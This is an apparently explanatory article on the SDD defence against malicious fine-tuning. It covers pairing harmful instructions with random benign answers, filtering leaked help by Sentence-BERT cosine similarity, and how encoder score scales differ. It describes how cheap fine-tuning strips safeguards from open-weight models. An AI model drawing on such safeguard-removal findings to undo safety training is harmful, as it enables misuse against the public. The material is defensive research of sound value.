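# Filtering Safety Training Data by Sentence-Embedding Similarity to Avoid Leaking Harmful Information

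## Why some safety training pairs harmful instructions with unrelated answers

Some safety training datasets for large language models match each harmful instruction, a request the trained model should not help with, to a well-written answer to an unrelated question. The dataset's builder draws each answer at random from a pool of benign answers. Most answers therefore don't fit their instructions, as intended, but occasionally one gives real help with the harmful instruction, which is called a leak. Filtering by sentence-embedding similarity is meant to catch these leaks. A sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into a single vector of fixed length, encodes the instruction and the answer, and the builder draws a new answer whenever the two vectors point in too similar a direction.

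The published basis for this step is one paragraph of one paper, *SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. *SDD* describes the filter but gives no similarity score above which an answer should be removed, and reports no test of whether the filter catches anything. The paper is mainly about a defence against people who retrain a published model to remove its safeguards. Both the unrelated answers and the need for a filter follow from that defence.

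### Refusals, open weights and malicious fine-tuning

A language model begins with pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across an enormous amount of text. The result writes fluently and follows instructions badly. Supervised fine-tuning improves on that with a much smaller set of examples, each an instruction together with the answer that the developer would like to see. For an instruction $x$ and an answer $y$ made up of tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, training lowers the cross-entropy loss

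$$L(x,y;\theta) = -\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}).$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, which training adjusts, and $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$ is the probability the model gives to a token of the answer, given the instruction and the answer's earlier tokens. The loss falls as the desired answer becomes more probable. The formula has no term for how well the answer fits the instruction, so the same procedure will teach the model to give the desired answer whether or not it fits.

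In refusal training, developers collect harmful instructions and supply a polite refusal as the desired answer, or they use reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's judgements of competing answers steer the training. The trained model declines to explain how to make a bomb, but it probably still knows whatever it learned about bombs during pre-training.

This becomes a problem with open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and train further because the developer has published the weights. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best proprietary ones by only several months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists malicious fine-tuning, which is further training on harmful examples to remove a model's safeguards, among the reasons why the safeguards of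 open-weight models are much easier to remove than those of closed ones.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a policy paper, describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as ten adversarially designed examples compromised a model's safety training for under 20 US cents. The experiment covered the open-weight Llama-2 and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which outsiders can fine-tune because OpenAI sells this as a service. Chen and colleagues cite a separate result in which 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs were enough to bypass the safeguards of several models. They also note that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken safeguards, which they call benign fine-tuning and treat as a different problem.

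A company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the data its customers upload, but nobody screens the data used to fine-tune published weights. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker with full access to the parameters who may use any data and any loss function, so a defence has to be in the weights before release. Whether weights can carry such a defence is an open question. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that leading methods for making a model unlearn hazardous knowledge have failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes it as unclear whether developers can build in enough resistance to meaningfully hinder misuse.

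### A defence that lets the attacker break the model

Refusal training aims to make a model reject harmful instructions. Chen and colleagues propose a less demanding goal, which is that the model does not produce harmful responses. A model that can no longer answer anything properly meets this goal as well as one that refuses. A defender could therefore aim for a model that works normally until someone fine-tunes it maliciously, and then stops giving usable answers to any instruction.

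The general idea is older than Self-Degraded Defense (SDD). *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) credits it to Henderson and colleagues, and implements it with "gradient traps" that make performance collapse under harmful fine-tuning. *CTRAP* (2025) likewise degrades a model's core capabilities in response to such training, so that an attacker cannot misuse its general abilities. Both methods need specially designed training objectives, whereas SDD needs only the ordinary loss given above and an unusual set of examples.

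SDD trains a model to respond to harmful instructions with good answers to unrelated ones. One pair in the paper matches the request "Tell me how to cyberbully a child" with a biographical text that begins by introducing J.K. Rowling as a British author. After enough such pairs, the model answers harmful requests with competent but irrelevant prose. An attacker who then trains the model on harmful instructions and harmful answers must make this high-quality general text less likely. If doing so also damages the model's general ability to write such text, the attacker ends up with a model that has no safeguards but is of little use. If the model had instead answered with a stock refusal, the same training would have removed only the refusal.

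### The argument and its gaps

Chen and colleagues put this into a formula. Write $y_c$ for the harmful answer in the attacker's data and $y_o$ for the answer that the model gave before the attack. They describe the attack as maximising the probability that $y_c$ beats $y_o$ in a comparison, and rewrite that probability as

$$p(y_c \succ y_o \mid x) = \frac{\dfrac{\pi_*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}}{\dfrac{\pi_*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)} + \dfrac{\pi_*(y_o \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_o \mid x)}},$$

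where $\pi_\theta$ is the model under training and $\pi_*$ is an "optimal policy", the ideal model that the training aims at. From the place of $\pi_*(y_o \mid x)$ in the denominator they infer that this term will decrease during the attack, and hence that the model becomes less likely to produce text like $y_o$. Since $y_o$ is high-quality text, general capability suffers.

The inference is invalid as written. Training changes $\theta$, but $\pi_*$ is a fixed target that does not depend on $\theta$, so it cannot decrease. Only $\pi_\theta$ can change. With $\pi_*$ held constant, the fraction grows when the model gives less probability to the harmful answer and more to its original one, which is the opposite of what an attacker wants. The informal claim may well still be true. The probabilities of all possible answers to $x$ add up to one, so an attack that makes the harmful answer more likely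 has to take probability from other answers. It is plausible that the model's original answer loses probability, but the formula does not establish this.

Chen and colleagues also make a larger assumption, that the damage spreads from harmful prompts to all prompts. Even if the attack makes the Rowling biography less likely as a reply to the request about cyberbullying, the model may not get worse at writing about Rowling when somebody asks about her, let alone at arithmetic. The attacker's examples contain only harmful instructions, and a model might learn a new habit for those and leave the rest alone. Chen and colleagues also expect the damage to spread to harmful instructions that the attacker never included, producing "irrational" output instead of a newly learned willingness to help. Only experiments can settle whether training generalises in these ways. *A Few Steps Further* (2026)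 gives some reason for caution, as it finds that attacks on a model defended with CTRAP, a neighbouring method, can bring back much of its harmful behaviour while its capability falls only in part.

The paper also offers a theorem in support of the relaxed goal. The theorem treats a language model as a selection of features with a linear classifier on top. Some features, called "invariant", predict the right output reliably, and others, called "spurious", do so only through unstable correlation. The theorem also assumes that the maliciously fine-tuned model is a weighted blend of the original model and a near-optimal model for the attacker's task. Under these assumptions, general accuracy is lower after the attack than before in some parameter settings. In these settings, the original model has more invariant features and fewer spurious ones than the attacker's near-optimal model.

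That is only an existence claim, and it leaves open whether any real model fits such a setting. The proof also contains an error. Its final inequality can't hold for any feature counts, because the supposedly smaller side contains every term of the other side plus more positive terms. The theorem survives because the inequality a few lines earlier does have solutions. One is an original model with 100 invariant features and one spurious feature, and a near-optimal model for the attacker with 50 invariant and ten spurious features, where the two models share no features. More importantly, the theorem doesn't depend on how the original model answers harmful instructions. It would apply equally to a model that refuses and one that recites biographies, so the case for unrelated answers rests on the informal argument and the experiments.

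### The training pairs

SDD's data set has 8,000 pairs. The harmful instructions come from BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers for safety research, and are split evenly across 14 categories, with about 570 in each. The categories include terrorism, weapons and child abuse, but also "controversial topics, politics", misinformation about laws and ethics, and non-violent unethical behaviour. The category affects the risk of a leak because different requests call for different kinds of help. Someone who wants to build a weapon needs a procedure, which few general-purpose answers contain, while someone who wants one-sided political material could make some use of ordinary paragraphs.

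The answers come from Alpaca and LIMA, two public data sets for teaching models to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues discard the original questions, draw a random answer for each harmful instruction, and use the similarity filter to decide whether to keep that answer.

Training on the pairs is plain supervised fine-tuning, and a developer can apply it after pre-training, after an earlier round of fine-tuning or after reinforcement learning. The published settings are 500 steps with a batch size of 24 pairs and a very low learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$. This amounts to 12,000 examples, or one and a half passes through the data, so the model is trained on each pair once or twice, including any that leaks harmful information.

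A leak would directly train the model to answer a harmful instruction helpfully. It would also remove SDD's defense for that instruction, because if the model's original answer already resembles what the attacker wants, the attacker has little to train away and so does little damage to the model. The paper has no experiment on how much a handful of leaks among 8,000 pairs would matter in practice.

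Chen and colleagues concede that changing the subject is an odd way to refuse a request, and that most people in AI safety prefer models that refuse openly. They therefore made a variant, SDD_reject, which adds a fixed statement before each unrelated answer in the training data. The statement begins "I refuse to answer your question for responsible and ethical reasons" and warns that an irrational answer follows. They report that SDD_reject refuses explicitly more often than plain SDD, as judged by GPT-4, and is about as resistant to attack. The added statement does not prevent leaks, because an answer that helps with the harmful instruction still helps when it follows a refusal.

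### Earlier uses of mismatched answers

SDD was not the first method to train on deliberate mismatches. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, used them to make a model forget harmful behaviour. Their main tool is gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training backwards: it raises the loss on harmful answers until the model stops giving them. Used alone it tends to wreck the model, which then prints blank space or gibberish in reply to harmless questions too. Yao and colleagues therefore add two further terms. One keeps the model's output on normal prompts close to that of the original model. The other, the random-mismatch loss, trains the model to answer each harmful prompt with random responses from the normal data set:

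$$L_{\text{mismatch}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{x \in H} \sum_{r \in R} L(x, r; \theta).$$

Here $H$ is the set of harmful prompts whose answers the model should forget, $R$ is the set of random responses, and $L$ is the cross-entropy loss given earlier.

Their reasoning is almost the reverse of SDD's. A model can stop giving a harmful answer because it has forgotten that answer or because it has forgotten how to write. They use random answers, which are grammatical, to prevent the second outcome, whereas SDD uses them to cause it, though only for an attacker. The evidence that random answers help is mixed. With the small model OPT-1.3B, adding the mismatch loss raised the quality score on normal prompts from −3.838 to −2.982 and made the replies to harmful prompts far more varied, but the rate of harmful replies to the training prompts rose from 1% to 6%. The two runs also used learning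 rates that differed by a factor of ten, so the mismatch loss may not be the only cause of the improvements. With Llama 2, the quality score also improved, but the answers to normal prompts moved further from those of the original model.

Yao and colleagues define the random responses as having "no connection" to the harmful prompts, but they describe no test of this. In their experiments on harmfulness, the normal data were questions and answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of factual questions. Such answers seem unlikely to help with a crime, but nobody measured this. They also tried replacing the random answers with one fixed refusal and found no significant difference in their metrics. Someone whose aim is unlearning can therefore avoid leaks altogether by using the same harmless sentence every time, without visibly worse results. This would not work for SDD, whose argument requires the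 original answers to be rich enough that losing them harms the model.

Selective Knowledge negation Unlearning, or SKU, makes its mismatches out of harmful material. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, first train a deliberately bad model. It learns the harmful answers to harmful prompts, and for each prompt it also learns several random harmful answers that belong to other prompts. A further term pushes its behaviour on normal prompts away from that of the original. They then take the difference between the bad model's weights and the original weights, $\tau_{\text{bad}} = \theta_{\text{bad}} - \theta_o$, and subtract it from the original:

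$$\theta_u = \theta_o - \tau_{\text{bad}}.$$

The resulting model $\theta_u$ should lack what the bad model gained. The mismatched answers seem to contribute substantially to this. With the full method, the rate of harmful replies to the training prompts was 3% for all three models tested. Without the mismatched answers, it was 25.5%, 28.5% and 34.5%.

SKU's formal definition excludes only the prompt's own answer from the draw. Liu and colleagues describe the borrowed answers as not directly related to the prompt, but two prompts about the same crime could easily have interchangeable answers, and the procedure doesn't check for this. This hardly matters for SKU, because it already trains deliberately on the right harmful answers and subtracts whatever the bad model learns. An accidental match only adds a little more of what another part of the method supplies. SDD keeps what its model learns,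 so an accidental match is a defect there, which may explain why Chen and colleagues, unlike Liu and colleagues, wrote a relevance check into the procedure.

Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, applied SKU to Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 models while training them to keep their medical knowledge. Prompts written to get around safeguards still drew harmful output from the SKU models in 5.7% to 11.9% of cases, compared with 21% to 42% for models trained with plain gradient ascent, which doesn't use random mismatches.

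### What counts as a leak

A leak is a training answer that gives real help with the harmful instruction it is paired with. Whether an answer is a leak depends on the pairing. Instructions for opening a jammed lock are good advice on their own, but they become a leak when randomly paired with a question about burglary. Removing dangerous texts therefore cannot clear the answer pool of potential leaks, because most texts that could leak are not dangerous in their original context.

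Liu and colleagues used a similar distinction when they had GPT-4 grade their models' output. They counted a reply as harmful if it gave detailed help with the prompt, if it was irrelevant to the prompt but gave detailed help with another harmful prompt, or if it gave no help but contained sensitive words. Only the first kind of reply would be a leak if it appeared in SDD's training data, because the other two don't help with the instruction they are paired with. Text that helps with a different harmful prompt still doesn't belong in a pool of benign answers.

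An answer can also share a harmful request's topic without helping anyone carry out the request. Chen and colleagues illustrate the danger with a request for bomb-making instructions and an answer that describes how to synthesise nitroglycerin, which is both on topic and helpful. An account of how Alfred Nobel made his fortune from dynamite is on the same topic but contains nothing useful to a would-be bomber. Advice to parents on recognising online bullying is very close in subject to the request about cyberbullying but has the opposite purpose. An answer can also help without appearing to share the topic. A template for a warm, persuasive letter to donors never mentions fraud, but it would be useful to someone who has asked how to run a charity scam.

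Chen and colleagues do not distinguish between an answer that is relevant to a harmful instruction and one that helps someone carry it out. Their stated worry is that a pair might "inadvertently convey harmful information", but their remedy is to make sure the answer is irrelevant to the instruction, and they measure relevance by how similar the two texts are in meaning.

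## How a sentence encoder scores the relevance of an answer

The filter's encoder processes the instruction and the answer separately, so the score can only reflect information kept in their two vectors. Which information is kept depends largely on the encoder's training examples.

### From text to vector

An encoder first splits the text into tokens and looks up a starting vector for each one. A transformer, the kind of neural network that also underlies large language models, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, has 12 layers in its base version and 24 in its large one. Each layer updates every token's vector using information from the other tokens. The final vector for "charge" therefore differs between a text about batteries and one about a court case, which is why researchers call these vectors contextual.

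A text of 300 tokens has 300 contextual vectors and a text of ten tokens has ten, so there is no direct way to compare them. The encoder therefore pools each text's vectors into one, most simply by averaging them:

$$u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i,$$

where $h_i$ is the contextual vector of token $i$ and $n$ is the number of tokens. Some encoders instead take the largest value in each coordinate, or keep only the vector of a special marker at the start of the text. In each case, the resulting sentence embedding has the same number of coordinates however long the text is. This number is the embedding's dimension, and common values are 384, 768 and 1,024. With averaging, one useful sentence in a long answer has little influence on the embedding.

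### Cosine similarity

The filter compares the embedding $a$ of the instruction with the embedding $b$ of the answer by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert} = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}.$$

The numerator is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. Dividing by the vectors' lengths makes the score depend only on their directions, so doubling every coordinate of an embedding leaves the score unchanged. The score is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

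Suppose an instruction has the three-dimensional embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the builder draws an answer with the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0). Both vectors have length one, so the score is their dot product, 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. An answer at (0, 0.6, 0.8) overlaps with the instruction only in the second coordinate and scores 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. An answer at (0, 0, 1) has no overlap and scores 0. A builder who rejected scores above 0.5 would redraw only the first answer.

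For vectors of length one, the cosine gives the same information as ordinary distance. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, gives a short proof that one minus the cosine equals half the squared distance. In the example, the instruction and the closest answer differ by 0.2 in each of two coordinates, so the squared distance is 0.08. Half of that is 0.04, which equals one minus their cosine of 0.96. A filter that measured distance between normalised embeddings would therefore rank all answers in the same order as one that used the cosine.

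### Sentence-BERT

Chen and colleagues compute their embeddings with Sentence-BERT, which Reimers and Gurevych (2019) developed to make large numbers of comparisons feasible. BERT usually compares two sentences by taking both as a single input and outputting a score for the pair. A model used this way, called a cross-encoder, has to run once for every pair. Reimers and Gurevych estimate that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences, which form 49,995,000 pairs, would take about 65 hours on a modern graphics processor.

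Sentence-BERT runs once per sentence instead. It consists of two copies of BERT with identical weights, called a siamese or twin network, and each copy turns one sentence into an embedding. Encoding all 10,000 sentences takes about five seconds, and computing the cosine similarities between their embeddings takes about 0.01 seconds.

SDD's filter hardly needs the twin design's speed. It compares each instruction with one answer at a time, so 8,000 instructions need 8,000 joint computations, plus one for every redraw. The 65-hour estimate implies about 214 pairs a second, so 8,000 pairs would take less than a minute. Training answers are often longer than single sentences, but even if scoring were a hundred times slower, it would take only about an hour. The twin design is more useful for comparing every instruction with every answer in the pool. With 50,000 answers, there would be 400 million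 pairs, which would take about three weeks to score jointly, while the twin design would need to encode only 58,000 texts.

Pooling alone does not produce useful embeddings. Reimers and Gurevych tested encoders on seven collections of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. They measured how well the ranking of pairs by cosine score matched the ranking by human rating, using Spearman's rank correlation multiplied by 100. Averaging BERT's output vectors without further training gave a mean score of 54.81 across the seven collections, below the 61.32 from averaging the word vectors of GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. The base version of Sentence-BERT scored 74.89.

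The improvement came from less than 20 minutes of fine-tuning on two collections for natural language inference, SNLI with 570,000 sentence pairs and MultiNLI with 430,000. Each pair has a label for whether one sentence entails the other, contradicts it or does neither. During training, a temporary classifier receives the embeddings $u$ and $v$ and the absolute difference between them in each coordinate, and predicts the label:

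$$o = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_t\,(u, v, |u-v|)\big).$$

Here $W_t$ holds the classifier's weights, and the softmax turns its outputs into probabilities for the three labels. Training adjusts both the classifier and the encoder to make the correct label more probable. Users then discard the classifier and compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which training does not use. Reimers and Gurevych attribute the method's success mostly to the difference $|u-v|$, which they say brings similar pairs closer together and moves dissimilar pairs apart. On development data, the correlation was 80.78 with the difference and 66.04 without it.

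Processing the sentences separately can lower accuracy, depending on the task. After training on similarity ratings alone, the base versions of Sentence-BERT and the BERT cross-encoder scored about the same (84.67 and 84.30). On arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, Sentence-BERT scored about seven points lower than BERT when the test topic was missing from the training data. Reimers and Gurevych explain that BERT can compare two arguments word by word, while Sentence-BERT has to place each one correctly in the vector space without access to the other. The filter has the same limitation, because its encoder must embed an answer about locks without access to the instruction, which could be about burglary or an unrelated topic such as bread.

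### How training defines similarity

Reimers and Gurevych trained versions of Sentence-BERT for several kinds of similarity. In the argument data, two texts count as similar only if they make similar claims for similar reasons. In another experiment, sentences from the same section of a Wikipedia article count as closer than sentences from different sections. For this they used triplets of an anchor sentence $a$, a positive example $p$ and a negative example $n$, and minimised

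$$\max\big(\lVert s_a - s_p\rVert - \lVert s_a - s_n\rVert + \epsilon,\ 0\big),$$

where $s$ is a sentence's embedding. The loss reaches zero once the positive example is closer to the anchor than the negative one by a margin $\epsilon$, which they set to 1. One anchor is about the broadcaster Alice Arnold joining the BBC's radio drama company. Its positive example is about media attention she received, and its negative example is about her enthusiasm for golf. An encoder trained for similarity of meaning would have little reason to prefer one of these over the other.

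A question and its answer rarely mean the same thing, and neither entails the other. For example, "How can I get into a locked house?" is nearly a paraphrase of "What is the best way to enter a home without a key?", but a useful answer would cover latches and pins and might never mention a house. An encoder trained on paraphrases or entailment learns to give the two questions similar embeddings. The filter needs to compare a question with an answer, so the more suitable encoder is one trained on question-answer pairs, which learns to place a question near its answer.

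Developers usually train question-answer encoders with a contrastive loss. For a question $q$ with a matching text $d^+$ and a number of non-matching texts $d_j^-$, the version known as InfoNCE is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(q,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(q,d^+)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{\cos(q,d_j^-)/\tau}}.$$

Here $q$ and $d$ are the embeddings of the texts, and $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature. The loss falls when the matching text scores higher than the others, which are often the answers to other questions in the same training batch. The training task is therefore very similar to the filter's, because in both the encoder must separate an answer that fits a question from more or less random answers that do not. But the matching text in training was written for the question, whereas a leak answers another question and happens to help with this one, so it may score lower than an answer written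 for the purpose.

Many general-purpose encoders learn from both kinds of pairs. E5, a family of encoders introduced in *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training* (2022), learns from text pairs collected across the web. *Multilingual E5 Text Embeddings* (2024) describes two training stages for the multilingual version. The first stage's data include Stack Exchange questions with answers, Reddit comments with responses, and prompts with responses. The second stage's data include natural language inference and duplicate questions. Users can tell E5 which comparison to make by adding a prefix to each text. The model card *E5-large* on Hugging Face recommends "query" for one text and "passage" for the other when searching for answers, and "query" for both when looking for paraphrases. A filter built on E5 should therefore mark the harmful instruction as a query and the candidate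 answer as a passage.

Benchmark results confirm that measuring similarity in meaning and judging relevance are separate tasks. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's model card *bge large en v1.5* compares encoders on ten tests of similarity in meaning and 15 tests of retrieval, which is finding passages relevant to a query. Sentence-T5-XXL, an encoder with 4.86 billion parameters, scores 82.63 on similarity, slightly above E5-large-v2 at 82.05. On retrieval it scores only 42.24, against 50.56 for E5-large-v2 and 51.68 for BGE-small, whose embedding has just 384 dimensions. Sentence-T5's developers trained it on question-answer data and then on natural language inference, so training on question-answer pairs evidently does not guarantee good retrieval. Retrieval scores are therefore a better guide than similarity scores when choosing an encoder for the filter.

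Chen and colleagues cite Reimers and Gurevych but don't say which checkpoint (set of trained weights) they used. The choice matters because "Sentence-BERT" now refers to many checkpoints. For example, *Safe-Embed* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2024) tested one fine-tuned on 1.17 billion sentence pairs and another specialised for paraphrases. If SDD used the paraphrase model or an original one trained on natural language inference, its filter probably favours answers that restate the instruction or share its subject over answers that would help someone follow it.

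An encoder trained on paraphrases would suit a slightly different check, in which the dataset builder compares the harmful instruction with the question the answer was originally written for. This compares two requests, as paraphrase training does. The check would still miss answers that help with requests unlike the ones they were written for.

### Why scores from different encoders are not comparable

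In the Hugging Face discussion *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*, the user karmiq reported how two encoders scored the same pairs of words. "Cat" and "clock" scored 0.87 in a multilingual E5 model and 0.04 in a multilingual paraphrase model. Both encoders ranked "mouse" closest to "cat", then "house", then "clock", but E5 scored all three between 0.87 and 0.90.

Kim and colleagues measured this on a larger scale. They drew 500 safe and 500 unsafe prompts from BeaverTails, which also supplies SDD's harmful instructions. They shuffled the prompts, split them in half, and compared each prompt in one half with each prompt in the other. This makes 250,000 pairs, although the paper reports 25,000. The table shows their results for six of the eleven encoders. The last column is calculated from their figures.

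| Encoder | Mean score of random pairs | Standard deviation | Standard deviation after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT-all | 0.092 | 0.109 | 0.12 |
| text-embedding-3-large (OpenAI) | 0.127 | 0.084 | 0.10 |
| Sup-SimCSE | 0.185 | 0.135 | 0.17 |
| LLM2vec-Llama3 | 0.480 | 0.067 | 0.13 |
| Sentence-T5-XXL | 0.656 | 0.053 | 0.15 |
| Sentence-T5-Base | 0.721 | 0.043 | 0.15 |

A threshold of 0.5 is almost four standard deviations above the average for random pairs in SBERT-all, so a filter with that encoder would accept nearly every answer. In Sentence-T5-Base, the same threshold is five standard deviations below the average, so the filter would reject nearly every answer and keep redrawing. Kim and colleagues compared prompts with other prompts. Pairs of instructions and answers would have somewhat different averages, but the gap between the encoders is too large for this to matter much.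 Even a published threshold for SDD would be of little use without the encoder checkpoint.

Part of the difference comes from the dimension. If embeddings pointed evenly in all directions, random pairs would have an average cosine of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions. The standard deviation shrinks as $d$ grows because chance agreements and disagreements between coordinates cancel out more fully. For Sentence-T5-XXL, which has 768 dimensions, it would be about 0.036. Its random pairs actually average 0.656 with a standard deviation of 0.053, so the dimension cannot explain why its scores are so high.

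The average is high because the embeddings are spread unevenly through the space, a property called anisotropy. For independently drawn vectors of length one, the average cosine equals the squared length of their mean vector, so an average of 0.721 implies a mean vector of length 0.85. The Sentence-T5-Base embeddings therefore all point in roughly the same direction, and differences between texts appear as small deviations from it. For SBERT-all, the mean vector has a length of only 0.30.

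Kim and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the scores:

$$\cos_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\cos_{\text{orig}} - \cos_{\text{mean}}}{1 - \cos_{\text{mean}}}.$$

An average random pair now scores 0 and two identical texts still score 1. A raw score of 0.9 becomes 0.89 in SBERT-all but only 0.64 in Sentence-T5-Base. The rescaling also makes the spreads more alike, with standard deviations across all eleven encoders ranging from 0.04 to 0.14 before and from 0.10 to 0.17 after. Rescaling makes thresholds easier to compare between encoders, but it does not make an encoder better at finding leaks, because the order of the pairs within each encoder stays the same.

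The temperature $\tau$ in the contrastive loss also affects the scale. Suppose that a question has $N$ non-matching texts which all score lower than the matching one by the same gap $g$. The loss then treats the matching text as having the probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + N e^{-g/\tau}}.$$

E5's developers used about 32,000 non-matching texts per question and a temperature of 0.01. With these settings, a gap of 0.10 is enough to raise the probability to one half, whereas a temperature of 0.05 would require a gap of 0.52. Training at a low temperature therefore achieves a low loss while all scores stay in a narrow band. One of E5's developers gave karmiq the same explanation, adding that 0.05 is the default for sentence-transformers, the software library for Sentence-BERT models, and that the lower value improved ranking in preliminary experiments. The low temperature does not explain why the band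 lies close to 1. A plausible reason is that the embeddings already point in similar directions before contrastive training, and the loss does little to spread them out once the gaps are wide enough.

The *E5-large* card gives a typical score range of 0.7 to 1.0. BAAI gives a range of about 0.6 to 1 for its first BGE models, which it also trained at a temperature of 0.01. BAAI warns that a score above 0.5 therefore does not show that two sentences are similar, and says version 1.5 has a more reasonable distribution of scores. Both cards emphasise that the order of the scores matters, not their absolute values. In another discussion, *Cosine Similarity is always HIGH*, a user of the GTE encoders complained that unrelated sentences scored 0.79, and received a similar reply.

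A search engine can return the top results whatever their scores, but a filter checks one answer at a time and needs a threshold for when a score is too high. In the discussion *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, a user wanted to remove documents unrelated to a topic but struggled to choose a threshold because the scores were so close together. The suggested remedy was to stretch the scores to a range of about −1 to 1. This makes them easier to read, but the threshold shifts along with the scores, so the filter rejects exactly the same texts. The builder still has to find the right threshold by looking at scores from the actual data.

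### When the cosine is arbitrary

For some embeddings, even the order of the scores may be meaningless. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows this for matrix factorisation, a linear method used in recommender systems. The model represents each user and each item as a vector, and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. For example, two items at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Dividing every item's second coordinate by ten and multiplying every user's by ten leaves every prediction unchanged, but raises the cosine between the two items to 0.98.

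Whether training allows such rescaling depends on its regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme solutions. With a penalty on the product of the user and item matrices, all rescaled versions are equally good. In one extreme case, every item has a cosine of exactly zero with every other item. With separate penalties on the two matrices, the solution is unique except for rotations, which do not affect the cosine. Steck and colleagues leave open whether this solution gives the best similarities. Their proofs cover only linear models, but they expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems. They suggest training directly on cosine similarity as one remedy.

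Bouhsine replies that the problem comes from the training, not the cosine. If embeddings must have length one throughout training, their coordinates cannot be rescaled arbitrarily, because that would change their lengths. Normalising them only after training does not help, because an arbitrary scaling has already shaped their directions. The proof of the main claim overlooks that changes in different coordinates can cancel out. For instance, four items at (±0.71, ±0.71) all keep length one if the squared first coordinates grow by half and the squared second coordinates shrink by half. Such cancellation is very unlikely with thousands of varied items, so the argument holds in practice.

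Bouhsine counts sentence-transformers among the systems that normalise during training. This is true of encoders trained with the contrastive loss above, which contains the cosine, but not of those trained with the original Sentence-BERT objective for natural language inference, where the classifier works on embeddings of any length. In principle, a version of the problem exists for that objective, because shrinking one coordinate of every embedding and enlarging the matching weights in $W_t$ changes the cosines but not the predictions. It seems to have done little harm in practice, since the cosine scores agree fairly well with human ratings, and Reimers and Gurevych got roughly the same results when they used distances instead. An encoder trained on the cosine is still the safer choice for the filter.

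### Input limits and newer encoders

Every encoder also has a maximum input length. E5-large and BGE-large cut texts off after 512 tokens, or roughly 380 English words. The rest of the text has no effect on the embedding, so help that comes late in a long answer cannot raise the score. Other encoders have longer limits. BAAI lists 8,192 tokens for OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 and for its own BGE-M3, released in January 2024. A limit of that size should rarely cut off ordinary training answers.

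Some developers now build encoders from large language models instead of smaller models like BERT. LLM2vec, one of the methods that Kim and colleagues tested, takes a model that processes text from left to right, lets each token also use information from later tokens, and then trains the model contrastively. Others have added artificial data. The review *Recent advances in text embedding* (2024) describes a multilingual E5 model trained partly on 500,000 examples generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with 150,000 different task descriptions in 93 languages. An encoder that accepts such descriptions might let a filter's builder search for passages that would help someone carry out a request, which fits the definition of a leak more closely than general similarity does.

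A more recent example, *Training LLMs to be Better Text Embedders through Bidirectional Reconstruction* (2025), adds a training stage before the contrastive one but keeps the InfoNCE loss, with a temperature of 0.05. Its non-matching texts include hard negatives, which resemble a correct match without being one. These could help the filter because they train an encoder to separate passages that answer a question from passages that only share its topic. If the instruction asks for a bomb, such an encoder might score a biography of Alfred Nobel lower than a recipe for nitroglycerin.

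## Random matching, checking and resampling, step by step

Chen and colleagues build SDD's training pairs in two steps. In "Random Match", they give each harmful instruction a randomly drawn answer. In "Irrelevance Selection", they check the pair and replace the answer if it is too similar to the instruction.

In the second step, Chen and colleagues check the random matches for pairs that could leak harmful information, such as the bomb request with the nitroglycerin answer. They grant that random matching rarely produces such a pair. To catch the exceptions, they compute "the semantic embeddings of each instruction-answer pair" with Sentence-BERT. If the cosine similarity exceeds a threshold, they draw a replacement from the answer pool and "ensure its lack of relevance".

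The phrase about embeddings of each pair could suggest a single embedding for the instruction and answer together. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) does join an instruction and its response into one text, embed it with Sentence-BERT and compare it with another joined pair, to relate a model's false statement to the training example behind it. But a cosine within a single pair requires two vectors, so SDD's step makes sense only if the instruction and the answer each get their own embedding.

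With a limit on the number of tries added, the procedure is as follows:

```
for each harmful instruction x:
    a = sentence embedding of x
    repeat up to m times:
        draw an answer y at random from the answer pool
        b = sentence embedding of y
        if cosine(a, b) <= t:
            store the pair (x, y)
            go to the next instruction
    if all m answers scored above t:
        set x aside for a person to deal with
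```

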